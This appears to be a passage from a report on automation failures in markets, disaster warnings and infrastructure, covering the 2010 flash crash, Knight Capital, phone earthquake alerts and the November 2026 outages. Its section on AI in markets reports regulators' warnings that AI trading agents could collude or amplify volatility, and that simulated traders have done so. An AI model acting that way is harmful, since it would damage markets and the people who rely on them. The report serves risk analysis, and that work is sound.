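Other accounts put more weight on the state of the market. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found unusual order flow in the hours before the crash. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund only posted offers and waited for buyers, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available. In 2015 US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that these had added to the imbalance on 6 May.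 Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year.

High-frequency traders are often blamed too. Kirilenko and colleagues compared changes in these traders' holdings with price changes, second by second, and found the same relationship during the crash as on the three previous days, so the traders had not panicked or changed strategy. However, their normal strategy included getting rid of contracts quickly, which had been harmless the day before. During the crash it made things worse, because they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause as the price fell further.

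The study can't show what would have happened without these traders, because prices and holdings affect each other. It also doesn't independently confirm the regulators' account, which drew partly on an early version of the study. The order was probably a trigger that did so much damage only because the market was already thin, which is close to what Perrow's theory of accidents predicts.

### Five seconds without trading

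The pause at 2:45:28 was automatic. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The exchange's software halts trading if such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, a little over half a percent at the time. For the next five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. An auction then set a new price.

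CME Group credits this pause with bringing buyers back. The timing fits, but a single pause at a low point is weak evidence, since the price might have turned anyway. Individual shares add a little support, because they had no equivalent pause and many kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny because the only remaining bids were placeholders that nobody had expected to use.

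This doesn't isolate the effect of the pause either. The regulators found that the sudden price moves had triggered safety limits in many firms' automated systems, which then stopped trading shares. Stopping was prudent for each firm because the data might have been wrong, but together the stops removed the buyers that the market needed, much as individually cautious robotaxis can block a city's streets.

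The whole episode lasted about 36 minutes and looks mild by the lost-service measure, but the losses fell on whoever happened to sell in that time. The exchanges later cancelled trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, so people whose shares sold for a penny got them back, but people who sold at half price did not.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how missing one server during a software update cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

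The fault took nine years to develop:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled a customer's order. They didn't retest the old function.
3. In 2012 engineers wrote code for a new New York Stock Exchange programme. To switch it on, they reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
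4. In late July a technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the eighth.
5. When trading opened on 1 August, the setting started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg didn't know when to stop.

The eighth server turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

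Knight had installed the new code in stages, which is usually good practice, but this didn't help because the danger was in the old code and the new programme only began on 1 August. Having eight servers didn't help either, because the faulty one kept running the wrong task and the seven healthy ones couldn't stop it.

The SEC found that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the loss. A control that compared orders leaving the system with orders entering it could also have prevented the loss, by showing that 212 incoming orders had become millions.

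An enforced position limit would have contained the damage even if nobody had found the fault. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in under a second, and a $100 million limit would have stopped trading after about 41 seconds. At the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would then have lost about $7 million.

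From 8:01 am, an internal system sent Knight Capital's staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but it hadn't been designed to raise alarms, and staff generally didn't read its messages. At 9:30 senior staff saw the firm's positions growing, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits on them, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The people overseeing the system therefore had to remember the limits and work out the cause from late figures, while the firm lost an average of $10 million a minute.

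They also had no procedure for disconnecting it. The technology team tried to repair the system while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, a natural response to trouble after an update. Removing it activated Power Peg on those servers too, so all eight now had the fault.

Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data after a disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

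The wider market coped much better than Knight, which merged with a competitor within a year. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for over half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so some investors got bad prices and others got good ones. But trading continued, and customers could use other brokers.

### Circuit breakers, price bands and kill switches

Circuit breakers, price bands and kill switches each stop a different kind of failure. A circuit breaker halts a whole market after a large fall. In the US, trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the day. A price band blocks trades in a single stock at prices too far from its recent average. A kill switch cancels one firm's open orders and prevents it from sending more.

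A market-wide circuit breaker would not have stopped Knight. The firm was buying about as much as it was selling, so its trading was unlikely to move the index much. Price bands might have slowed trading in the roughly half of the 154 stocks whose prices moved more than 5%. A kill switch was the right tool, although it would have left Knight holding whatever it had already bought.

Circuit breakers date from the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell by 22.6% in a day. People still did most of the trading, but some was already program trading, in which computers help to buy or sell whole baskets of shares. Many funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling more futures as prices fell. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the share market.

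The 1987 crash is a reason not to assume that slower markets fail less severely. Prices fell more than twice as far as in 2010, and the Dow took about two years to regain its peak. However, part of the fall may have been a lasting change in what investors thought shares were worth, which no trading system could have reversed in half an hour. Program trading can't fully explain the crash either, because the CFTC (1988) noted record declines on foreign exchanges too, and many of those exchanges had little program trading.

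Trading halts can also increase selling. Suppose a 7% fall would close the market for the day, the market is already down 6%, and a fund must raise cash by evening. The fund will sell now, even at a poor price, because it may not be able to sell later. If enough funds do this, their sales push the market to the 7% limit. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a theory of it in 1994.

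One example is the circuit breaker China introduced in January 2016, which stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January the market fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening. After trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in a minute or two. The authorities dropped the system after four trading days. Investors also had bad news about the currency that week, so the rule didn't cause the whole fall, but the rush to sell after the first halt is what the theory predicts.

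The American experience was better. The US circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, and an industry review concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Exchanges and trading firms, which had an interest in the result, took part in that review. Still, the American thresholds are much further apart than the Chinese ones were, and a 15-minute halt gives a fund less reason to rush than a closure until the next day, while the five-second pause of 2010 gave it almost none.

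Price bands on single stocks are easier to study than market-wide circuit breakers because they are triggered much more often. A 2017 paper listed in the SEC's *Research and Analysis* examines large, short-term price reversals. This is a sensible measure because a price that quickly bounces back had probably fallen for lack of buyers, while one that stays down probably reflected real news, and a halt can only delay that kind of fall.

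### Official assessments of AI in markets

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little sign that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, insurance underwriting or trading. One reason was that firms thought it too unpredictable. The committee, which monitors risks to the whole UK financial system, expected the risks from AI to grow, possibly quickly.

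Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) also warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond to the same trigger in similar ways.

The committee's main worry about AI agents is that firms may ignore the harm to others if markets become more prone to sharp moves. Firms' caution has kept AI out of core trading so far, but they may therefore abandon it sooner than is in the public's interest. In November, committee member Jonathan Hall added that trading agents might collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Experiments with simulated traders have produced similar behaviour.

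The International Monetary Fund concluded in October 2024 that AI could make markets more efficient but also more volatile under stress, and suggested that exchanges review their circuit breakers. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which has warned about shared models, began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI.

Breeden raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden also thinks it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does, and Knight's 1,500 trades a second support that view. But a switch aimed at one model could recreate the problem of 2010. If copies of the model supplied 40% of the buy orders, switching them all off would remove those orders when sellers most needed them. The authorities would have to know the model's share of the market in advance and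 have some idea of who would buy in its place.

Neither the March record nor Breeden's June speech attributes a market-wide failure to modern AI, but that is weak evidence of safety because AI agents have done little of the core trading. Markets faced a severe test in March 2026, when war in the Middle East pushed the UK government's two-year borrowing costs up by a percentage point. Hedge funds with similar positions cut their borrowing against UK government bonds by £19 billion, or 21%, and markets kept working. This is encouraging about today's automated markets, but AI agents had little part in it.

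Investigators might also struggle to recognise a failure caused by AI. Kirilenko and colleagues had to infer from trading patterns which accounts belonged to high-frequency traders, because the records didn't identify them. Tracing a crash to a particular AI model would be even harder unless firms had to record which model placed each order.

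## Disaster warnings and emergency response

Protecting people from an earthquake, flood or fire takes a chain of five steps. Automation has gone furthest at the start of it.

| Step | What machines do now | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Seismometers, river gauges, cameras and phones report by themselves | Confirm camera sightings; call for help |
| Forecast | Physics-based and learned models predict where the hazard will go | Compare models and write warnings |
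| Warning | Software sends earthquake alerts without approval | Decide on most flood, tsunami and evacuation alerts |
| Dispatch | Software locates callers and suggests the nearest crew | Question callers and assign crews |
| Action on the ground | Drones photograph damage and models grade it | Take shelter, search and rescue |

One unreliable step can make the whole chain fail even when the others work. Suppose the first four steps each work 95% of the time and the last works half the time. The whole chain then works 41% of the time. Perfect detection would raise that to only 43%, whereas improving the last step to 60% would raise it to 49%.

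### Earthquake alerts from ordinary phones

An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower, more damaging ones. Electronic messages travel faster than both, so people some distance away can get a few seconds to take cover. Japan, Mexico and the US west coast detect the first waves with networks of seismometers, which many countries can't afford. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones instead:

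1. A phone that is plugged in and lying still monitors its accelerometer, the sensor that rotates the screen. If it detects a sudden tremor, it sends the reading and a rough location to Google.
2. Google's servers check whether reports from many phones fit an earthquake and estimate its location and magnitude.
3. If the estimate is above 4.5, the system sends alerts. People who should expect light shaking get "Be Aware", an ordinary notification. People who should expect moderate or stronger shaking get "Take Action", which fills the screen and sounds an alarm even on a silenced phone.
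4. The servers revise the estimate as more phones report, and can enlarge the area they warn.

Richard Allen, Marc Stogaitis and colleagues evaluated Android's earthquake alert system in *Science* in 2025 and found only three false alerts among 1,279, two of them caused by thunderstorms that shook many phones at once. Dumé (2025), in *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes*, reports that from 2021 to 2024 the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and issued alerts for about 60 of them, sending some 18 million alerts a month. According to Stogaitis (2025), in *Android Earthquake Alerts*, the number of people with access to any earthquake warning system rose from 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion, largely because of Android. The median error in the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years.

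The alerts did less well on timing. Of the 1.56 million people who answered a survey attached to them, 36% said their alert arrived before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards. People chose whether to answer, so these figures may not represent everyone who got an alert.

### What happened in Turkey

On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey at 4:17 am, and a second large one followed later that day. Together they killed more than 55,000 people. The Android system was running, but it estimated the first earthquake at between 4.5 and 4.9. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so it underestimated the energy at least 20,000-fold. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* gives the results:

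| | "Take Action" alerts | "Be Aware" alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First earthquake, as it happened | 469 | About 500,000 |
| Second earthquake, as it happened | 8,158 | Just under 4 million |
| First earthquake, re-run with a corrected algorithm | 10 million | 67 million |

About ten million people could have received the strongest warning up to 35 seconds ahead, but roughly one in 21,000 did. A "Be Aware" alert can't override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting, so it was little use to people asleep in buildings that were about to collapse.

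The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* lists three causes of the failure. The algorithm used too short a stretch of data to measure the earthquake's full strength, many phones produced unreliable readings, and the system's own weaker alerts made phones vibrate, which disrupted the algorithm further. A median error of 0.25 is of little use for judging failures like this one, because the median doesn't depend on how large the worst errors are.

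The re-run shows that Google's engineers fixed faults they knew about, but it is weaker evidence of how the system will perform in the next great earthquake, because they had this one's data when they changed the algorithm. The new algorithm also takes 24 seconds to reach a magnitude estimate of 7.4, according to two Spanish geophysicists quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones*. Damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 km a second, so by then they have covered about 84 km. People closer than that can be warned in time only if an earlier, lower estimate is high enough to trigger the alarm.

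Earthquake Network, a phone app, did better than Android's warning system in the same earthquake. It provided up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking, according to *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*. The app reaches only people who choose to install it, but its success shows that Android's poor warning wasn't an unavoidable result of using phones. It also supports the case for backups that work differently from the main system.

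### A smaller earthquake in daylight

The magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara on 23 April 2025 was a fairer test of the corrected system. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, found in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026) that the phones detected it in 5.3 seconds, sooner than conventional stations. Within 30 km of the epicentre, 560 phones responded, while there were only two official stations. The system alerted over 16 million users. The researchers calculated that 90% of the people in the shaken region could have had a timely warning of at least weak shaking if they had a working Android phone, with a median warning time of 56 seconds.

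But the strongest alert, "Take Action", failed again. About 8 million people felt moderate or stronger shaking. Only about 117,000 of them could have received the alert, and it would have arrived 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking reached them. The system's final magnitude estimate was 6.04, which was less than 0.2 off, but that error made the alert area far too small. Meeting the target for magnitude therefore doesn't ensure that a system warns the people who most need it.

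Most of those people had already received the "Be Aware" alert, and many were awake to see it because it was 12:49 pm. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night it would have woken few people. In Stogaitis's earlier account, people who felt moderate to strong shaking had between a few seconds and 20 seconds of warning. That result looks much better, but only if we ignore which alert they received.

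The warnings may also have made the system less able to measure the aftershock that came about two minutes after the main earthquake. The aftershock set off only 1,084 phones, and the system estimated its magnitude at 4.13, too low for an alert. Other agencies put it between 4.7 and 5.9. One possible reason for the low estimate is that people had picked up their phones to read the first alert, and phones measure shaking poorly when they are being held.

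Operators often publish the number of people they alerted, but this is a poor measure of benefit. California Governor's Office's *California's earthquake warning system notified over one million people* (2026) describes the alerts that ShakeAlert, a system that uses seismometers, sent for a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits in June 2026. ABC7 News' *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* explains that the system sends alerts even where it expects only weak shaking, and that people very near the epicentre probably feel the earthquake before the alert arrives. Many of the million were far enough away to need no protection. A better measure would be how many people had time to take cover before they felt dangerous shaking.

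In countries with no public warning system, even a poor one is better than none. Venezuela, where deadly earthquakes struck in June 2026, has only Google's alerts, according to Boone and Rodriguez (2026) in *What to know about earthquake early warning systems*. Google describes its system as a supplement to national ones. Harold Tobin, who directs the seismic network of the US Pacific Northwest, asked the BBC whether some governments might decide not to build their own because of Google's work. If they did, the free service could leave a country less protected than a national system would against its largest earthquakes, which are the hardest for Google's algorithm. Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well" in Turkey but took about two more years to publish the figures, so until then governments had little evidence on which to base that decision.

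### False alarms from software and from people

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system, sent a false warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. Phones sounded nearly 200 miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area (Fang, 2025, *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*). USGS traced the error to false readings from five stations. Three were affected by a communications fault between Reno and the data centres, one had a broken seismometer, and one in a city picked up local noise. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) adds that the safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

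Warning systems compare several stations so that one broken instrument can't trigger an alarm. But three stations that appeared to confirm each other were all affected by one communications fault, the kind of shared failure the beta-factor model would predict. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) describes several more false earthquakes, of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8, that the US system reported in March 2026. These reports set off no loud phone alarms.

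Japan's system made a larger error on 16 October 2026, when it mistook a deep magnitude 6.9 earthquake off Kamchatka for one of 9.9 near the Kuril Islands, which would have been the strongest ever recorded. The alarm sounded on millions of phones and disrupted trains, although the strongest shaking in Japan was 1 on a scale that goes up to 7. Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026) reports that the Japan Meteorological Agency cancelled the alert after eight minutes. The agency issued no tsunami warning, according to AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026), so the error didn't affect the decision to evacuate the coast, which is slower and potentially more disruptive. The agency later found two malfunctions and had repaired them by 17 November, according to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological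 Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*.

A false alarm in Sichuan that August shows how little time these systems have. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) reports that a private institute's network estimated the earthquake's magnitude at 7.7 in the fifth second, 6.4 in the sixth and 3.7 in the seventh. The actual magnitude was 4.7. Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the panic. But in a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake, that delay would have given everyone two seconds less warning and expanded the zone where the warning comes too late from a radius of about 18 km to about 25 km, roughly doubling its area. No person could make that choice in time, so someone has to make it in advance, when setting the rule for issuing warnings.

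People also send false alarms. On 13 January 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for an attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The recorded drill message included the words "this is not a drill". The worker confirmed the alert when the software prompted for it. Federal investigators found that the agency had let one person send an alert alone and had no plan for withdrawing one. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, although officials knew within minutes that there was no missile.

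On 29 November 2026, officials in Washington State set off tsunami sirens too early after earthquakes near Alaska (Chitnis, *WA reviews tsunami siren procedures after false alarm from Alaska earthquake*, 2026). Residents panicked and evacuated, according to OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026). The evacuation amounted to an unplanned drill, and traffic backed up in Ocean Shores as people tried to reach higher ground (KIRO 7, *False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities*, 2026).

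The automated systems corrected their false alerts sooner than Hawaii's staff did, but three or four cases are too few to show that software generally does. False earthquake alerts are also easy to correct, because seismologists can see within minutes that there was no earthquake. Requiring a second person to approve the alert and writing a cancellation message beforehand would have helped in Hawaii at little cost.

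It is unclear how much false alarms harm trust. In Google's worldwide survey, 79% of people who got an alert but felt nothing still found it very helpful. But after the Marmara earthquake, people who felt nothing were more likely than others to say they would trust the next alert less.

### Good warnings that reached people too late

The National Weather Service issued a flood watch on the afternoon before the Texas floods of 4 July 2025. At 1:14 am on 4 July, it issued a flash flood warning for Kerr County, hours before the Guadalupe River peaked. In the watch, the Service had predicted less rain than fell in the worst places, but the warning came early enough for people to walk uphill. More than 130 people died across central Texas, most of them in Kerr County.

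The warning went directly to mobile phones, but it was the middle of a holiday night, coverage along the river was patchy, and children at the summer camps had no phones. The county had no flood sirens there. Its emergency coordinator was ill in bed, its chief executive was out of town and its sheriff was asleep, they later told state legislators. At 4:22 am a firefighter asked the dispatch centre to send the county's own phone alert and was told it needed a supervisor's approval. Some residents received that alert more than an hour later.

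Better AI forecasts would have done little about any of this, but a much simpler machine, a siren triggered by a river gauge, might have helped. It sounds when the water reaches a set height, even if no official is awake, and it wakes people who have no phone. Downstream, the town of Comfort had recently extended its sirens and linked one to a river gauge, and it reported no deaths. The flood also reached Comfort later, which gave the town more time, so the lack of deaths can't be credited to the sirens alone.

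Spain had a similar failure in October 2024. The national weather agency issued its highest warning for Valencia early in the morning, but regional officials didn't send the phone alert until after 8 pm, when people were already drowning. In Los Angeles in January 2025, officials ordered western Altadena to evacuate about nine hours after the Eaton fire started, and nearly all of that fire's victims died there. In each case, people held back a message that software could have delivered in seconds. Officials have reason to hesitate, because evacuations can kill people too, and the Washington sirens show how an evacuation can go wrong. With floods, unlike earthquakes, there is usually time for a compromise in which software would send the alert unless a named official stopped it within, say, ten minutes.

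### Emergency calls, fires and damage maps

The best experiment on AI in emergency calls is a randomised trial in Copenhagen, which Stig Blomberg and colleagues published in 2021. Software analysed calls for signs of cardiac arrest. By itself it recognised 85% of cases, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. When the software raised an alert, the researchers showed it to only some of the dispatchers.

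| | Cardiac arrests | Recognised by dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher saw the alert | 318 | 296 (93.1%) |
| Dispatcher did not see it | 336 | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference could easily be due to chance. Fewer than one in five of the software's alerts was correct, so dispatchers had good reason to trust their own judgement. Testing the software alone would have suggested a large benefit, but the trial of dispatchers using it didn't find one. Newer systems may do better, but vendors' figures on accuracy or calls handled can't show that.

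Much of the evidence on automated wildfire detection comes from its operators. Cal Fire, California's fire service, uses AI to look for smoke on more than a thousand cameras. Its best-known example is a fire that began at about 3 am in July 2023 in a forest east of San Diego. The software alerted a captain, and crews put the fire out within 45 minutes. The early alert plausibly saved the forest, since few people are awake to report a fire at that hour. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar fires with and without cameras, counting the false alarms that staff had to check, and recording how large each fire grew. Early detection matters less in extreme wind, when crews may be unable to stop a fire they already know about.

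The evidence that automated flood forecasts are accurate is stronger than the evidence that they save lives. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google tested a learned model against records from 5,680 river gauges. For extreme floods, its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as the leading global system's same-day estimates. That could be a large gain for countries with few gauges. But the model forecasts in daily steps, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform on a river like the Guadalupe, which rose about eight metres in 45 minutes.

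Automated damage mapping has had at least one documented use in real disasters. Thomas Manzini, Robin Murphy and colleagues (2025) ran a model on drone photographs after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, and it graded the damage to 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. Drone teams at recent disasters had collected up to 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than experts on the scene could review. The researchers measured the model's speed, but not whether anyone got help sooner because of it.

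In another study, the group compared damage labels from satellite images with labels from drone images of the same 15,814 buildings after three hurricanes. The labels disagreed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels showed substantially less damage. A model trained on satellite labels would repeat that bias for every street it maps, and an agency that used its map to send inspectors or aid would miss some damaged homes.

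Evidence is thinnest on AI that decides which crew goes where during a disaster, but much simpler software has failed at a similar task. In October 1992 the London Ambulance Service began allocating ambulances with a computer system that needed accurate vehicle locations. When the locations were wrong, the system sent poorly chosen vehicles, callers rang again to ask where the ambulance was, and the extra calls and error messages slowed the system further. Staff returned to partly manual work the next day, and to paper when the system stopped completely nine days after its launch. They could do this because they had been using paper only days before, but a service that had relied on AI dispatch for ten years might not have that fallback.

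### Power, networks and the older weather models

Disasters tend to cut the electricity and communications that automated services need. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, about 95% of Puerto Rico's mobile phone sites were out of service. Android's earthquake alerts need a data connection, and Android phones act as sensors only when plugged in. A power cut after a large earthquake would probably disable many of these sensors just as aftershocks begin. Paper maps and radios depend on fewer other systems, which is a reason to keep them even if they are slower.

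An alert system that partly fails can be worse than one that sends nothing. On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County officials tried to warn people near one fire, but the evacuation message went to nearly 10 million residents. A congressional investigation found that the software had probably lost the map of the intended area, possibly because of a network disruption. A safer design would block any alert without a valid target area and notify the operator immediately.

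Weather services have so far kept the physics-based models that their AI models depend on. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts describes its AI model as a complement to its physics-based one. In December 2025 the US weather agency, NOAA, introduced a global AI model that needs about 0.3% of the computing power of its physics-based equivalent. NOAA kept the older model and combined 31 AI and 31 physics-based forecasts into a hybrid ensemble, which it found more accurate than either set alone. It also acknowledged that the first version of the AI model was worse at predicting tropical cyclone intensity.

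Both kinds of model still need observations, and missing measurements can make their forecasts less accurate. In early 2025 the National Weather Service cut back weather balloon launches at around a dozen sites because it was short of staff.

The agencies present AI as guidance for forecasters, but the number of forecasters also depends on budgets. The National Weather Service lost more than 500 staff in early 2025 and later received permission to hire about 450. On the night of the Texas flood, the local office had five people on duty instead of the usual two, so a shortage of forecasters doesn't explain the deaths. However, the office had no permanent warning coordinator, the person who prepares local officials to act on forecasts. Nobody has shown that filling the post would have saved lives, but acting on forecasts was the step that failed, and a more accurate model can't prepare officials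 to do that.

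## Outages, shared suppliers and security practice

In one week of November 2026, a series of outages in the United States grounded flights, cut office workers off from their email, disrupted banks and degraded a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). The outage with the fullest public record began in ageing equipment, although many people suspected AI had caused the outages. Any part AI played in the others was indirect.

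### The air traffic stoppage of 13 November

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November, a flood of data hit the telecommunications network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every 4 to 5 seconds, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). The FAA's older equipment could not handle that load, though an ordinary web server can. The flood disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft en route. The FAA halted departures nationwide at about 3:30 pm Eastern time and let them resume at 8:15 pm.

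About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the halt began, and all of them landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could still talk to pilots and track their aircraft. The halt also reduced the load on the weakened system, because almost no new flights departed and each landing left controllers with one fewer aircraft to handle. By contrast, Waymo's stalled taxis in San Francisco stayed in the street, and each one added to the disruption.

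Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although the FAA says the halt did not directly cause every cancellation. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, so the lost service lasted far longer than the halt. Stopping flights also carried some risk. If 100,000 of those passengers had each driven 300 miles instead, the extra 30 million miles would have caused about 0.3 road deaths on average.

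Altoona Mirror's *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026) reports the detailed explanation that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. Technicians had tried and failed to install a new router at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. On 13 November a technician forced the installation through although the router was having trouble configuring, unaware that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. This set off a cascade on a backup copper line that was supposed to protect the site, and the flood spread from there across the country.

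Bedford called the "bad installation" the preliminary root cause, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). The FAA's network contractor, L3Harris (2026), points instead to an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre made worse. According to Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026), Hewlett Packard Enterprise says that its device worked exactly as configured and that it doesn't make the router for which L3Harris has requested new software.

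Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and monitored the network inadequately, and that the FAA should have supervised the company better. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). The company welcomed the investigation and disputed Duffy's claim that it had withheld test logs.

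These accounts largely agree on the mechanism but differ over blame. In all of them, better practice could have reduced the damage. The failed attempt in October was a reason to find the fault before trying again. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked two sites, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, so faster detection might have shortened the halt considerably. There was also a precedent in 2009, when a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

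The FAA blamed its legacy network rather than its modernisation programme, but it has an interest in that explanation because Duffy is asking for $50 billion for upgrades. The old equipment couldn't handle the flood, but a step in replacing it triggered the flood. A service halfway through such a change can have the weaknesses of both the old and the new technology.

### The case for an indirect role for AI

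None of these explanations of the air traffic stoppage gives AI a role. For some of the other outages, politicians and executives have proposed an indirect one:

1. AI tools find security flaws much faster than people can, including flaws in code that is decades old.
2. Attackers have similar tools, so each flaw becomes dangerous sooner.
3. Operators install more fixes with less testing, and on working days instead of at weekends.
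4. Some of the fixes break old systems whose connections nobody fully understands.

Senator Mark Warner, a senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made this argument in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026). *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said fear of attack forces the company to deploy fixes at once, without the careful testing it used to do. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed some of the outages on a "deluge of patches". Forlini reports that Bank of America had 3,000 staff and 1,000 contractors working on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

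This is good evidence that operators are under pressure. Whether the pressure caused a particular outage is a separate matter, and the evidence varies.

| Outage | Cause given by the operator | Support for the patching argument |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | Dormant defect that appeared under heavy load | Weak, unless the defect came from a hurried security fix |
| Air traffic, 13 November | Router installation | None |
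| NSA network | Scheduled maintenance | Possible, since maintenance can include security fixes |
| Bank of America | Security patching | Fairly strong |

Microsoft (2026) traced its outage to a Windows defect in the servers that connect users to their email. At the time, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The company says its service would normally have coped with all three. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the defect came from a July update and that the outage reached 74 countries. This looks more like Perrow's combination of small faults than like a fix that caused a failure the day it was applied.

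EconoTimes' *Rubio Says Officials See No Link Between Recent U.S. Outages* (2026) reports the NSA's explanation. But a spokesperson for Warner's team told Forlini that badly installed patches were linked to that outage and to those at the banks. The *Washington Sun* reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress the same. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026) found that the *Sun*'s report relied on three anonymous sources and conflicted with official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA. Tangermann nevertheless presented the claim in a headline as an admission.

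On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed recent banking glitches to security patching in real time (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). He is in a position to know about his own bank, but a chief executive would also rather tell customers that the bank was protecting them than that it had been careless.

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero" information linking the outages to each other or to a malign actor (Price and Cooper, 2026, *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked*). The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) also reported no sign of a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. The patching argument could still be correct, because it concerns a pressure that many organisations share. If two banks rushed different fixes in the same week, any resulting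 outages would have no technical link.

Chance could also explain much of the cluster. If major outages happened independently at an average of one a week, about 17% of years would contain a week with five or more. Nobody has established the real rate. Reporters also look harder for outages once the first few have made the news.

### When haste is the lesser harm

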